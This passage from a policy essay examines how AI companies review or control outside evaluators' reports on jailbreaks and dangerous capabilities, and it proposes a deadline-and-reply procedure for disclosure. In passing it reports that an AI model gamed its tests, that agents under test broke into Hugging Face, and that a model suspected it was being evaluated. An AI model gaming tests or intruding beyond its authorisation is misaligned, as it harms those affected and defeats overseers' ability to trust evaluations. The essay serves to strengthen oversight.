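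There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. But a company can benefit from having the answers without training on them, for instance by checking which of several versions of a model does best. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch used a later set of problems, so the difference does not prove that the first score was improper. But the secrecy made an ordinary discrepancy look suspicious, and outsiders had no good way to rule out impropriety.

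Epoch then published the terms of the arrangement, including OpenAI's ownership of the problems, and set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When Epoch released a harder set of 50 problems in July 2025, again with OpenAI's funding, it disclosed the arrangement at the start and withheld 20 of them from OpenAI.

Withholding part of the test is a better safeguard than a promise not to misuse it, because Epoch can compare a model's scores on the shared and withheld problems. If OpenAI's model did much better on the problems the company had seen, that would be a warning sign of misuse. The private prompts in a jailbreak retest serve the same purpose. Disclosure alone would not have allowed that comparison, though it would have let the mathematicians decide whether to contribute and let readers treat the 25 per cent score with more caution from the start.

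## What AI companies and evaluators do now

An evaluator who wants to test a model before its release needs the provider's permission, and the provider can ask for control over the report in return. Someone who tests the public product has usually not agreed to such terms, so the provider has to rely on goodwill or its usage policy to influence what they publish. Bounty programmes are an exception, because they pay outsiders to attack released models but can require them to keep their findings confidential.

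### METR's changing terms

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, explains in its reports what it has agreed with companies. In three projects from 2026, companies had different powers over what METR published. None of the projects was a jailbreak test, but a provider could ask for any of these terms in exchange for giving early access to its safeguards.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies supplied non-public information and could later redact or anonymise it. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. A company could also leave the project without public notice before it approved its information for the report.

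METR calls these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. A company that can only redact its own data has less control over the conclusions. But a company may be able to hide more by leaving silently than by editing the report, because the company with the worst results has the most reason to leave, and readers wouldn't know it had taken part.

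In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal team had "required review and approval" of the text. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It also warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

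That right may have covered some of the most important conclusions. METR usually estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted this cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR therefore relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. It also used incidents OpenAI had disclosed to it to judge that the company would probably notice more serious misbehaviour.

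OpenAI had little reason to block either conclusion, because both were reassuring. METR did publish the embarrassing finding that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. But METR may not have needed OpenAI's consent for that, because it was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. It is still unclear what OpenAI would do about a damaging conclusion drawn from its confidential data.

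### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI could redact any non-public information but had agreed at the start that the team could describe the scope and terms of the work. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The team paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases,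 so readers can see where OpenAI's limit affected the evidence.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. That is more influence than METR had reported in June. METR also says it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. Readers normally cannot see this kind of self-restraint. METR stands by its conclusions. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

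Showing OpenAI early versions also improved the evidence. The team had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited it back after the team questioned, in its first private report, how the company had assembled the data. When the team noted in a second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts. During that last visit, the team also learned that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was part of an agent's name, not a stage of a project as it had thought. An outsider without the company's records could easily have published that mistake.

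A provider can also protect itself by limiting what outside investigators assess. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether the company's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could redact the investigators' account, but they did not see the company's separate report on the attack before it was published.

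### Contracts with other invited evaluators

OpenAI lists three reports that it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy before they were published. One is METR's report on GPT-5. The others are by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Irregular, which assessed GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't say whether its review changed any of them.

OpenAI has published awkward findings by evaluators it invited. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring. But OpenAI also reports that in 52 per cent of the samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected its behaviour was being tested.

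The contract excerpts that OpenAI published contain some details that matter to an evaluator with a damaging result:

- **Release of the model.** One excerpt counts a model as non-public only if OpenAI hasn't released that version by the proposed publication date. Waiting for the launch therefore removes one ground for secrecy, but the same excerpt still requires OpenAI's written approval.
- **Expiry.** Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. A jailbreak claim can go out of date within weeks, so this is close to permanent silence.
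- **Secrecy of the terms.** One excerpt makes the agreement itself confidential. An evaluator who signed it might need OpenAI's consent just to tell readers that OpenAI had approved the report. That makes the advance permission to describe terms in the Hugging Face investigation more valuable than it sounds.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it promises that no payment depends on the result. This rules out the most direct form of pressure, but assessors may still feel pressure to please OpenAI if they want to be invited to test the next model.

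Government institutes may have different terms. OpenAI lists its work with UK AISI and CAISI separately from these outside assessments, so the excerpts don't establish what control it has over their reports. Unfavourable results from UK AISI have reached the public. OpenAI itself reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, even in longer tasks where the model used tools. The public learned about CAISI's tests of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and an unnamed official, who disagreed about what the results meant. Neither explained whether a contract or government policy had kept CAISI from publishing the results itself.

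OpenAI has been more open about corrections that outsiders suggested to its own work. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it asked outside experts to review its method for estimating the worst misuse of the models. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Evaluators could publish a similar list of the corrections a provider asks them to make.

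### Official guidance on review

OpenAI, the leading AI companies' industry body and an international network of government institutes have each published advice on outside evaluations. None of this advice gives a model's provider the right to see a report before publication or rules out letting the provider veto the report.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook lists what a report should disclose, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The list doesn't include who reviewed the draft or what changed after the review, so an evaluator could follow it completely without mentioning that the provider had approved the text.

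The playbook also describes how OpenAI influences evaluations before there is a draft, by advising evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models. OpenAI asks those who measure capability to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable because a poor setup can make a capable model look weak. But in a jailbreak test, a provider that helps design the attack also learns what to block, so readers should know about its advice as well as its comments on the draft.

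The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described its members' practices in an August 2025 report. The Forum wants assessors to have independent judgment and be open about the limits of their work, but also to keep confidentiality agreements. For reviews of a developer's whole safety argument, it recommends repeated rounds of feedback between the assessor and the developer. It doesn't specify who decides if they still disagree, and it leaves rules for sharing findings to future work.

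Governments' guidance is no more specific. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results, so it offers little guidance on jailbreak claims. But the network does recommend *preregistration*, which means settling the aims and methods before collecting data. The network's definition includes reviewing and approving draft reports of the results before anyone sets up the model for testing.

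The Network doesn't say who should approve these draft plans. A provider's comments would be most trustworthy at this stage, because nobody yet knows whether the results will embarrass it. For example, the provider could point out that a plan names an outdated version of its model without knowing whether the correction would help or hurt its score.

### How FAR.AI notified the companies

Evaluators can let companies review their findings before publication even when the companies didn't invite the evaluation. Before releasing the AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues sent an unredacted version of their report to "frontier companies", asking for factual corrections and hoping to help them improve their safeguards. The public version includes one shortened transcript each from Gemini and Grok, and the affected providers received the unredacted transcripts.

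Timm and colleagues gave the companies notice and a chance to check the facts, but mention no power of approval or right to a published reply. They also don't say when they sent the report, how long the companies had to respond, whether any did, or what changed. Their headline results are dated the week of 13 July, and FAR.AI launched the leaderboard on 29 July, so the companies probably had the final figures for about two weeks at most.

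The report doesn't record whether or how the four companies replied, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this fact-check. They may all have checked the report carefully and found nothing wrong, or none of them may have responded.

The fact-check also may not have covered the text that most people read. Timm and colleagues describe sharing the technical report, but FAR.AI's exaggerated claims appeared in its press release and announcement. If the provider didn't see those before publication, it couldn't have corrected them.

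Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can still ask FAR.AI for the unredacted report. A neutral expert could use it to check the findings. A developer may also be able to use it to study successful attacks on a competitor's model, which could help the developer fix the same weakness in its own model but would also help it criticise the competitor.

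### Bounties that forbid publication

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher must apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit any jailbreak to the company, which grades it against criteria that the researcher can't see. According to the terms quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave in August 2026, OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's bars participants from revealing jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

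Under these bounty terms, researchers need the company's approval to publish, with no time limit. The terms can be stricter than those for invited evaluators. For example, someone who jailbreaks a public version of a model through OpenAI's bounty must keep the finding secret, even for non-commercial research, which one of OpenAI's contracts with assessors exempts.

A jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons could help someone cause mass casualties. Even after the company fixes it, the method might work with small changes or on another company's model. This is a strong reason to withhold the prompts and the model's answers, but a much weaker reason to stop a researcher from saying that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took a month to fix it.

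The terms also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Providers in the Frontier Model Forum can pass on the warning themselves through its arrangement for sharing this kind of information. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked for public data on how much those providers use the arrangement.

Bounty terms appear to put off some researchers. After OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, most reactions on the technology forum Hacker News were critical, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Commenters objected that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission, and one who was interested in the subject wrote that signing a confidentiality agreement was a lot to ask. A few forum comments can't show how many capable testers stay away, and people who are happy with the terms have less reason to comment.

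### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 lets anyone submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also report it to other affected companies. Researchers may publish their findings once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

This is notice followed by an embargo. The main weakness is that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe no deadline in case the researcher and Anthropic can't agree on a date. Software coordinators such as CERT/CC set one in advance to handle such disagreements. Without a deadline, Anthropic could in principle keep asking for more time, though a researcher who has signed no confidentiality agreement is in a better position to publish anyway.

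Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the biological programme to outside pressure, and the timing supports this explanation. Another possible reason is that security researchers have established habits for disclosing flaws, whereas few people have experience of safely publishing a method for getting a model's help with a bioweapon. Neither explanation justifies permanent silence about a biological jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed.

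The cyber channel also pays nothing, so a researcher currently has to choose between a programme that pays and one that allows publication. Anthropic has warned that researchers may sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them.

### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI leave jailbreaks out of their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. These programmes cover problems such as stolen company data or access to another user's account. Google excludes jailbreaks because it believes they take long-term work to fix. SpaceXAI sends people who find problems with its models to a general safety email address, from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated response.

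Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. A separate form is for content that is illegal in the user's country, and Google warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither tool has a place to explain the method behind a jailbreak, so someone with a universal jailbreak could report only individual answers.

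Security programmes may offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this promise may not protect jailbreak researchers if the programme excludes jailbreaks.

A company with no reporting channel gives up its best chance to review a claim before it is published. If the company first learns of a jailbreak from a public post, it can't correct a version number or prepare a fix beforehand. The researcher isn't bound by a bounty's confidentiality terms, but has no safe way to report a dangerous method to the people who could block it.

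Safety ratings don't necessarily reflect differences between companies' jailbreak reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The grade covers much more than jailbreak reporting, so Google can get the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic without a comparable programme.

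### The critics' own interests

The strongest criticism of current practice comes from two people who would benefit from changing it. Barton-Cooper has found serious universal jailbreaks in several families of models, according to AI Frontiers' *Rich Barton-Cooper*, so looser terms would let him publish more of his work. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for OpenAI before release and for the EU's AI Office afterwards, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*. Gleave also sits on METR's board. If companies had to work with more outside testers, organisations like his could gain influence and perhaps income.

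These interests are a reason to check their evidence, but they don't undermine all of it. The confidentiality terms are quoted, so the companies could easily correct any errors. Gleave was also criticising an organisation that gives FAR.AI access to unreleased models, and the criticism could harm him more than it helps. Their explanations of the companies' behaviour, such as fear of liability or outside pressure, are much less certain because they have no inside knowledge of the companies' decisions.

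They also accept the companies' best argument, that publishing a working jailbreak before the flaw is fixed could cause serious harm. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. The disagreement is mainly about whether companies should review conclusions and details of flaws already fixed, since keeping these secret does less to protect the public.

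### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues made a broader comparison with more favourable results, though mostly for ordinary security flaws. They examined 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Four are forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the others belong to coordinators such as CERT/CC and to public databases of AI incidents.

| Feature | Systems with it | Which AI companies' forms have it |
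|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | 3 of 12 | Anthropic's |
| Public disclosure | 9 of 12 | Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's two |
| Coordination with other organisations | 8 of 12 | Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's two |

The figure for public disclosure seems to contradict Barton-Cooper and Gleave, probably because the three company forms that allow disclosure cover security vulnerabilities in general, while the strict confidentiality terms belong to separate biological programmes. Google's form, for instance, directs reports of harmful content to another channel. Researchers are therefore probably less free to publish a biological jailbreak than the figure of nine out of 12 suggests.

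The figure for coordination may also include systems that coordinate only in some cases, since recipients don't share reports by default. Anonymity is the rarest of the three features. It matters more for jailbreaks than for most flaws because a tester may have broken the provider's usage policy to find one.

Many AI researchers didn't know that they could report flaws to OpenAI or Anthropic. One of OpenAI's reporting forms has seven fields, while the form for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI has 53. A short form is easier to complete but may not collect enough information to check the claim. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most forms either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

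A provider may therefore get early notice of a jailbreak and still not know which system the researcher tested. Better forms would fix some of the factual errors that companies now want to correct in drafts. Longpre and colleagues were arguing for their own form, FLARE-AI, which can send one report to several recipients, but anyone can check these features on the public forms.

### Current arrangements by degree of review

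None of the arrangements described here includes a promise to publish the provider's reply next to the evaluator's text, even though a reply would let the provider dispute the evaluator's conclusions without controlling them. OpenAI came closest to such a reply when it published its own report after the Hugging Face attack. In the table, "not stated" means the published accounts of the terms don't mention that degree.

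| Arrangement | Notice | Fact-check | Reply | Embargo | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Not stated; review for confidentiality | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, except for parts based only on public information |
| METR's risk report pilot | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Over the company's non-public information; it could also leave silently |
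| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation | Yes | Yes | Separate report by OpenAI | Not stated | Over non-public information |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological bounties | Yes | The company grades the submission | Not stated | No end date | Yes |
| Anthropic's cyber channel for Fable 5 | Yes | The company reviews the submission | Not stated | Yes, with timing to be coordinated | Not stated |
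| Google's, Meta's and SpaceXAI's security programmes | Jailbreaks excluded | No | No | No | No |
| A post on social media without warning | No | No | Only afterwards | No | No |

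## A review procedure with a deadline and no veto

A provider can correct an evaluator's mistakes without controlling the report. The evaluator can send the provider its factual findings, allow a week for objections backed by evidence, print the provider's reply, and publish on a date fixed at the start. Auditors of the US government and rating agencies in the EU already work in roughly this way, even though the organisations they assess often want a more favourable report.

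### How auditors and rating agencies give notice

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and describes the process in its *Agency Protocols* (GAO, 2019). After finishing its analysis, GAO meets the agency to confirm that the key facts are current, correct and complete. It may discuss preliminary conclusions but doesn't provide them in writing. GAO later sends the agency the full draft, usually with 7 to 30 days to comment.

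The agency must take a single position and explain any disagreement. If its explanation would materially change the report, the agency must send any supporting documents with it so that GAO can verify them. GAO then decides what to revise. The published report states whether the agency agreed, gives GAO's position on any disagreement, and usually reproduces the agency's letter in an appendix.

Under 31 U.S.C. § 718, GAO may not delay publishing a report because an agency missed the deadline to comment. It can allow more than 30 days only if the agency shows that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate.

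Parts of this system would suit jailbreak reports less well. GAO doesn't reproduce an agency's "technical comments", so readers can't see every correction the agency requested. The agency also decides which parts of a draft are classified or sensitive, a power a provider could misuse. And GAO can go to court to get an agency's records, whereas an evaluator depends on the provider to hand over its logs.

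Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, give much shorter notice. Under rules published by the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, an agency must notify the rated company at least a full working day before publication and give the main grounds for the rating, so that the company can point out factual errors. If the company confirms sooner that there are none, the agency can publish at once, according to ESMA's *Disclosure and Presentation of Credit Ratings* (2023). The published rating must state whether the company saw it beforehand and whether the agency then amended it.

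A newer regulation from the European Union (2024) covers ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The rater must give two full working days' notice before first issuing a rating and supply the underlying data free on request. This duty applies to ratings issued since 2 July 2026, as ESMA's *Application of two working day notification period* (2025) explains.

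ESMA's *Scope of two working day notification period* (2026) adds that the two days cover only the notice and the company's request for data. The rater may then publish without waiting for comments, so a company that asks for the data late on the second day may have no time to check the data before publication. An evaluator can avoid this by sending the data with the notice.

Both systems show that notice without a veto is workable. Neither set of rules comes with figures on how many errors the notice catches.

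### The steps

A similar procedure for jailbreak claims would have eight steps:

1. The evaluator moves the working prompts and dangerous answers into a separate file. The main text keeps the version, date, access route, settings, scoring rule and counts.
2. It leaves a dated copy of everything with a coordinator, including some variant prompts that it has not yet run.
3. On the same day, it sends each provider in the report the facts, the method and the data on that provider's own model, along with the publication date. The separate file goes through a secure channel, because the provider needs it for a repair. The conclusions come later.
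4. Each provider has seven days to propose corrections. It must identify the statement or response it disputes and send evidence, such as a release record or a filter log.
5. People who don't know the automated judge's verdicts relabel apparent failures as well as apparent successes, for every model, because correcting only one kind of error can distort the count.
6. The evaluator accepts or rejects each correction and gives a reason. It then sends each provider the final text about its model. The provider can write a reply of up to 300 words, which the evaluator prints next to the claim without editing, unless the reply contains harmful details.
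7. The evaluator uses the unused variants to test any repair, in case the provider has blocked only the reported prompts.
8. It publishes 21 days after the notice, whether or not a repair is ready. A public log lists each correction requested, who asked for it, what evidence they gave and what changed.

Seven days is the low end of GAO's usual range but much longer than the EU's minimum. A provider can check a version number in an hour but may need several days to read a hundred disputed responses. Three weeks is slightly longer than Anthropic took to deploy its new Fable classifier. Both figures are judgement calls, and others could be reasonable. The evaluator should announce its choices as a general policy before testing, so that nobody can adjust the deadline to suit a particular result.

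The evaluator could also invite comments on the setup before the test, as antivirus testers do under AMTSO's standard. If a test needs special access to an unreleased model, the evaluator and the provider should write these steps into their contract before the test begins. The provider could still remove trade secrets, but the report would mark each removal and the coordinator would hold the full text.

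### An invented claim, day by day

Suppose an evaluator finds a technique that gets two models, made by the invented companies Alder and Birch, to help with hacking. The evaluator tries the technique on the same 100 requests with each model, and calls a technique universal if it works on at least 75. An automated judge counts 78 successes for Alder's model and 76 for Birch's.

| Date | What the evaluator does | What the companies do |
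|---|---|---|
| Friday 26 February | Leaves a dated copy with the coordinator | Nothing yet |
| Monday 1 March | Sends both companies the facts and the prompts | Birch acknowledges; Alder doesn't |
| Thursday 4 March | Tries a second address at Alder | Alder doesn't answer |
| Monday 8 March | Closes the period for corrections | Birch has sent five, with evidence |
| Monday 15 March | Sends each company the final text about its model | Birch objects to the severity grade the next day |
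| Thursday 18 March | Closes the period for replies | Birch replies and reports a repair |
| Friday 19 March | Retests both models | Birch adds a sentence about the retest to its reply |
| Monday 22 March | Publishes | Birch's reply appears beside the claim |

Birch first points out that the draft names version 4.3 of Birch's model, but the company's release record shows that version 4.2 was running on the test dates. The evaluator accepts this correction. Birch also argues that four of the 76 successes contain useless code. Two outside programmers agree about three of them, which lowers the count to 73. The technique would then no longer qualify as universal on Birch's model.

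The same programmers have also relabelled the 24 apparent failures and found five real successes among them, which brings the final count to 78. Alder hasn't asked for any corrections, but the evaluator checks Alder's results in the same way, removing two successes and adding six for a total of 82. The technique therefore counts as universal on both models. A gap of four in 100 could easily be chance, so the report doesn't rank Birch's safeguards above Alder's.

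The evaluator has graded the jailbreak "high" for severity. Birch says it should be "low" because a freely available model can already do the same tasks. Part of this objection is factual, so the evaluator tests that model on the 78 tasks that Birch's jailbroken model completed, and it completes 31 of them. The evaluator adds this result to the report but keeps the grade. In its reply, Birch argues that the other 47 tasks are too simple to help a real attacker. Readers can compare the two arguments, and neither side needed the other's consent to publish.

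On 19 March, the reported prompts no longer work on Birch's model, but 29 of 50 unused variants do. The report therefore describes the status as "reported prompts blocked; method still works". Birch makes a second repair in April. The evaluator writes 50 new variants, finds that one works, and adds a dated note with the result.

Alder's silence doesn't change the publication date. The evaluator states in its report that it sent notices on 1 and 4 March and received no answer. It shouldn't claim that Alder refused to fix the problem, because both messages may have gone to an inbox that nobody reads. The method still worked on Alder's model in the retest, so the evaluator keeps the prompts private after publication. If Alder answers in April, the evaluator adds the reply and its date to the page.

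### Who settles a dispute

If the evaluator had wrongly rejected the correction about version 4.2, Birch could only have complained in its reply. A third party could check the release record and tell readers who was right. Three proposals would involve a third party, but they would give it very different powers.

The least ambitious option is FLARE-AI, a multi-recipient reporting form from Longpre and colleagues, who consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. FLARE-AI would make it much easier to notify every provider on the same day, but it doesn't provide a way to decide who is right. It can also pass reports to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities and has experience of handling disagreements.

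Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would do much more. It would accept reports all year, verify who sent them, and grade severity against a standard written with input from all the leading companies. Outside specialists would check the models' dangerous answers. The clearinghouse would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish and release figures on how often each model was jailbroken, how seriously, and how long fixes took.

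Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest a simpler appeal that companies could adopt now. An independent expert would review a company's severity grade. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would include the overrides in its published statistics. Dozens of overrides would be a sign that the company was grading its own flaws too leniently, even though any one of them might be justified.

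CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency grade jailbreaks and authorise their public disclosure. The two agencies would also meet providers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The government's response would depend on the risk, ranging from asking for a fix to limiting access to verified users or taking the model offline. The government could also help protect the systems that a jailbreak threatened.

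A government, unlike a nonprofit, can combine jailbreak reports with secret intelligence about attackers. But if officials must authorise disclosure, they still hold a power of approval, just as the provider would have. They could delay a report that made their own restrictions look excessive or embarrassed the country's AI companies.

A better arrangement would have a coordinator as independent as the clearinghouse but with narrower powers. Either side could ask the coordinator to rule on a factual dispute, and the ruling would appear next to the claim, but the coordinator couldn't stop or delay publication. The government would receive the report and could run its own tests. The evaluator would still grade severity, and any other grades would be printed beside the evaluator's.

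The European Union already requires something similar for complaints about ESG ratings. A rated company can complain about the data, the facts or how the rater applied its method, and the people who produced the rating can't take part in the inquiry. An outside coordinator would be more independent than their colleagues.

### Who pays, and how to limit capture

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the participating companies fund the clearinghouse's bounties, but they leave open who would pay its staff. Charging the providers seems fair because they sell the models and can afford it. A fee for each report would be a mistake because a provider could save money by discouraging reports. A yearly fee based on revenue, committed several years in advance, would make it harder for a provider to withdraw its money after a bad result.

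The EU's rules for credit rating agencies offer some useful protections. An agency's fees must reflect its costs and can't depend on the rating. According to ESMA, agencies must also name every rated company that supplies more than 5 per cent of their revenue. There are so few leading AI companies that all of them would exceed that threshold, since five providers sharing the cost equally would each supply 20 per cent. Disclosure wouldn't make the coordinator less dependent on them, so the coordinator would also need money from governments or charitable foundations.

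Credit rating agencies must also disclose which companies have asked them for an initial review or a preliminary rating, even if those companies don't hire them for a final one. This makes it harder for a company to shop around unnoticed for a generous agency. A jailbreak coordinator could similarly list every notice it receives, without technical details. If an evaluator quietly dropped a claim after talking to the provider, the entry would remain and others could ask what had happened.

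The people who make the decisions need rules too. In the EU, a lead analyst can't cover the same company for more than four years, and nobody who worked on a rating may take a senior management job at the rated company within six months. Brundage and colleagues want people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A coordinator should face a similar check, and no provider should vote in a dispute about its own model.

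### Evaluators with little time or protection

A lone researcher may not have time to answer corrections and relabel responses. FLARE-AI's form has only six required fields, and a coordinator could send the notices and track the dates. A researcher with little money could relabel a random sample of the apparent failures instead of all of them, and report the sample size.

Some evaluators should also be free to skip the process. The EU lets small ESG raters apply for relief from certain governance duties, though not from the two-day notice. According to EU Monitor, the regulation generally doesn't cover ratings that nonprofits publish for non-commercial purposes. An individual who posts a jailbreak claim without review should face no penalty under this procedure as long as the post leaves out the harmful details, though readers would see that nobody had checked the claim.

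Advance notice also puts the evaluator at risk, because the company learns who has been testing its model and could suspend the evaluator's account before the retest. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, describe a review of seven AI companies in which none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. They want companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to restrict the accounts of vetted researchers. OpenAI widened its protections after seeing an early draft of the study behind their brief. Until such promises are common, the coordinator could forward a report without naming the evaluator.

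### Models that nobody can repair

The developer of a model with public weights can't repair downloaded copies, but companies that run the model for customers can add filters. Those companies should get the notice too. The developer may also spot a factual mistake, such as testing a copy that someone else had modified.

But waiting three weeks for a repair would achieve little, so the evaluator could publish as soon as it had dealt with the corrections from the seven-day check. It should still keep the prompts private if they might work on other companies' models.

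### Dangers that can't wait

If criminals are already using a jailbreak, an evaluator shouldn't wait a week for the provider to check details such as version numbers. It should immediately send the same report to the provider and the government. If a public warning would help people protect themselves, the evaluator should also publish one that day, leaving out the prompts and stating that the provider hasn't yet checked it. The provider can check the facts afterward. GAO also skips agency comments in some cases, including when disclosing an investigation's results could put people at risk.

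Evaluators who want attention could claim that every jailbreak is urgent. Any evaluator who claims urgency should therefore have to give a specific reason, such as evidence of actual attacks, and the coordinator should record it. A provider that thinks the reason is weak could object in its reply.

### Correcting mistakes after publication

The hardest objection to answer is that an evaluator could publish immediately and correct mistakes afterwards. Most errors in a jailbreak report do little extra harm if they stand for a week, and skipping review removes the provider's best opportunity to pressure the evaluator. For a leaderboard based on well-known attacks, publishing at once with a policy of prompt, visible corrections would be reasonable.

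For a new universal jailbreak in a dangerous field, however, a later correction isn't enough, because the provider needs advance warning to fix it. The Fable dispute showed that a government could also act on a mistaken claim before anyone corrects it. That risk would be smaller if governments reproduced a jailbreak before restricting a model, as CNAS recommends.

Evaluators need a way to correct published claims anyway, because even accurate ones go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. Jailbreak claims could work the same way. The page about Birch's model would be marked "not tested on the current version" as soon as Birch released version 4.4.
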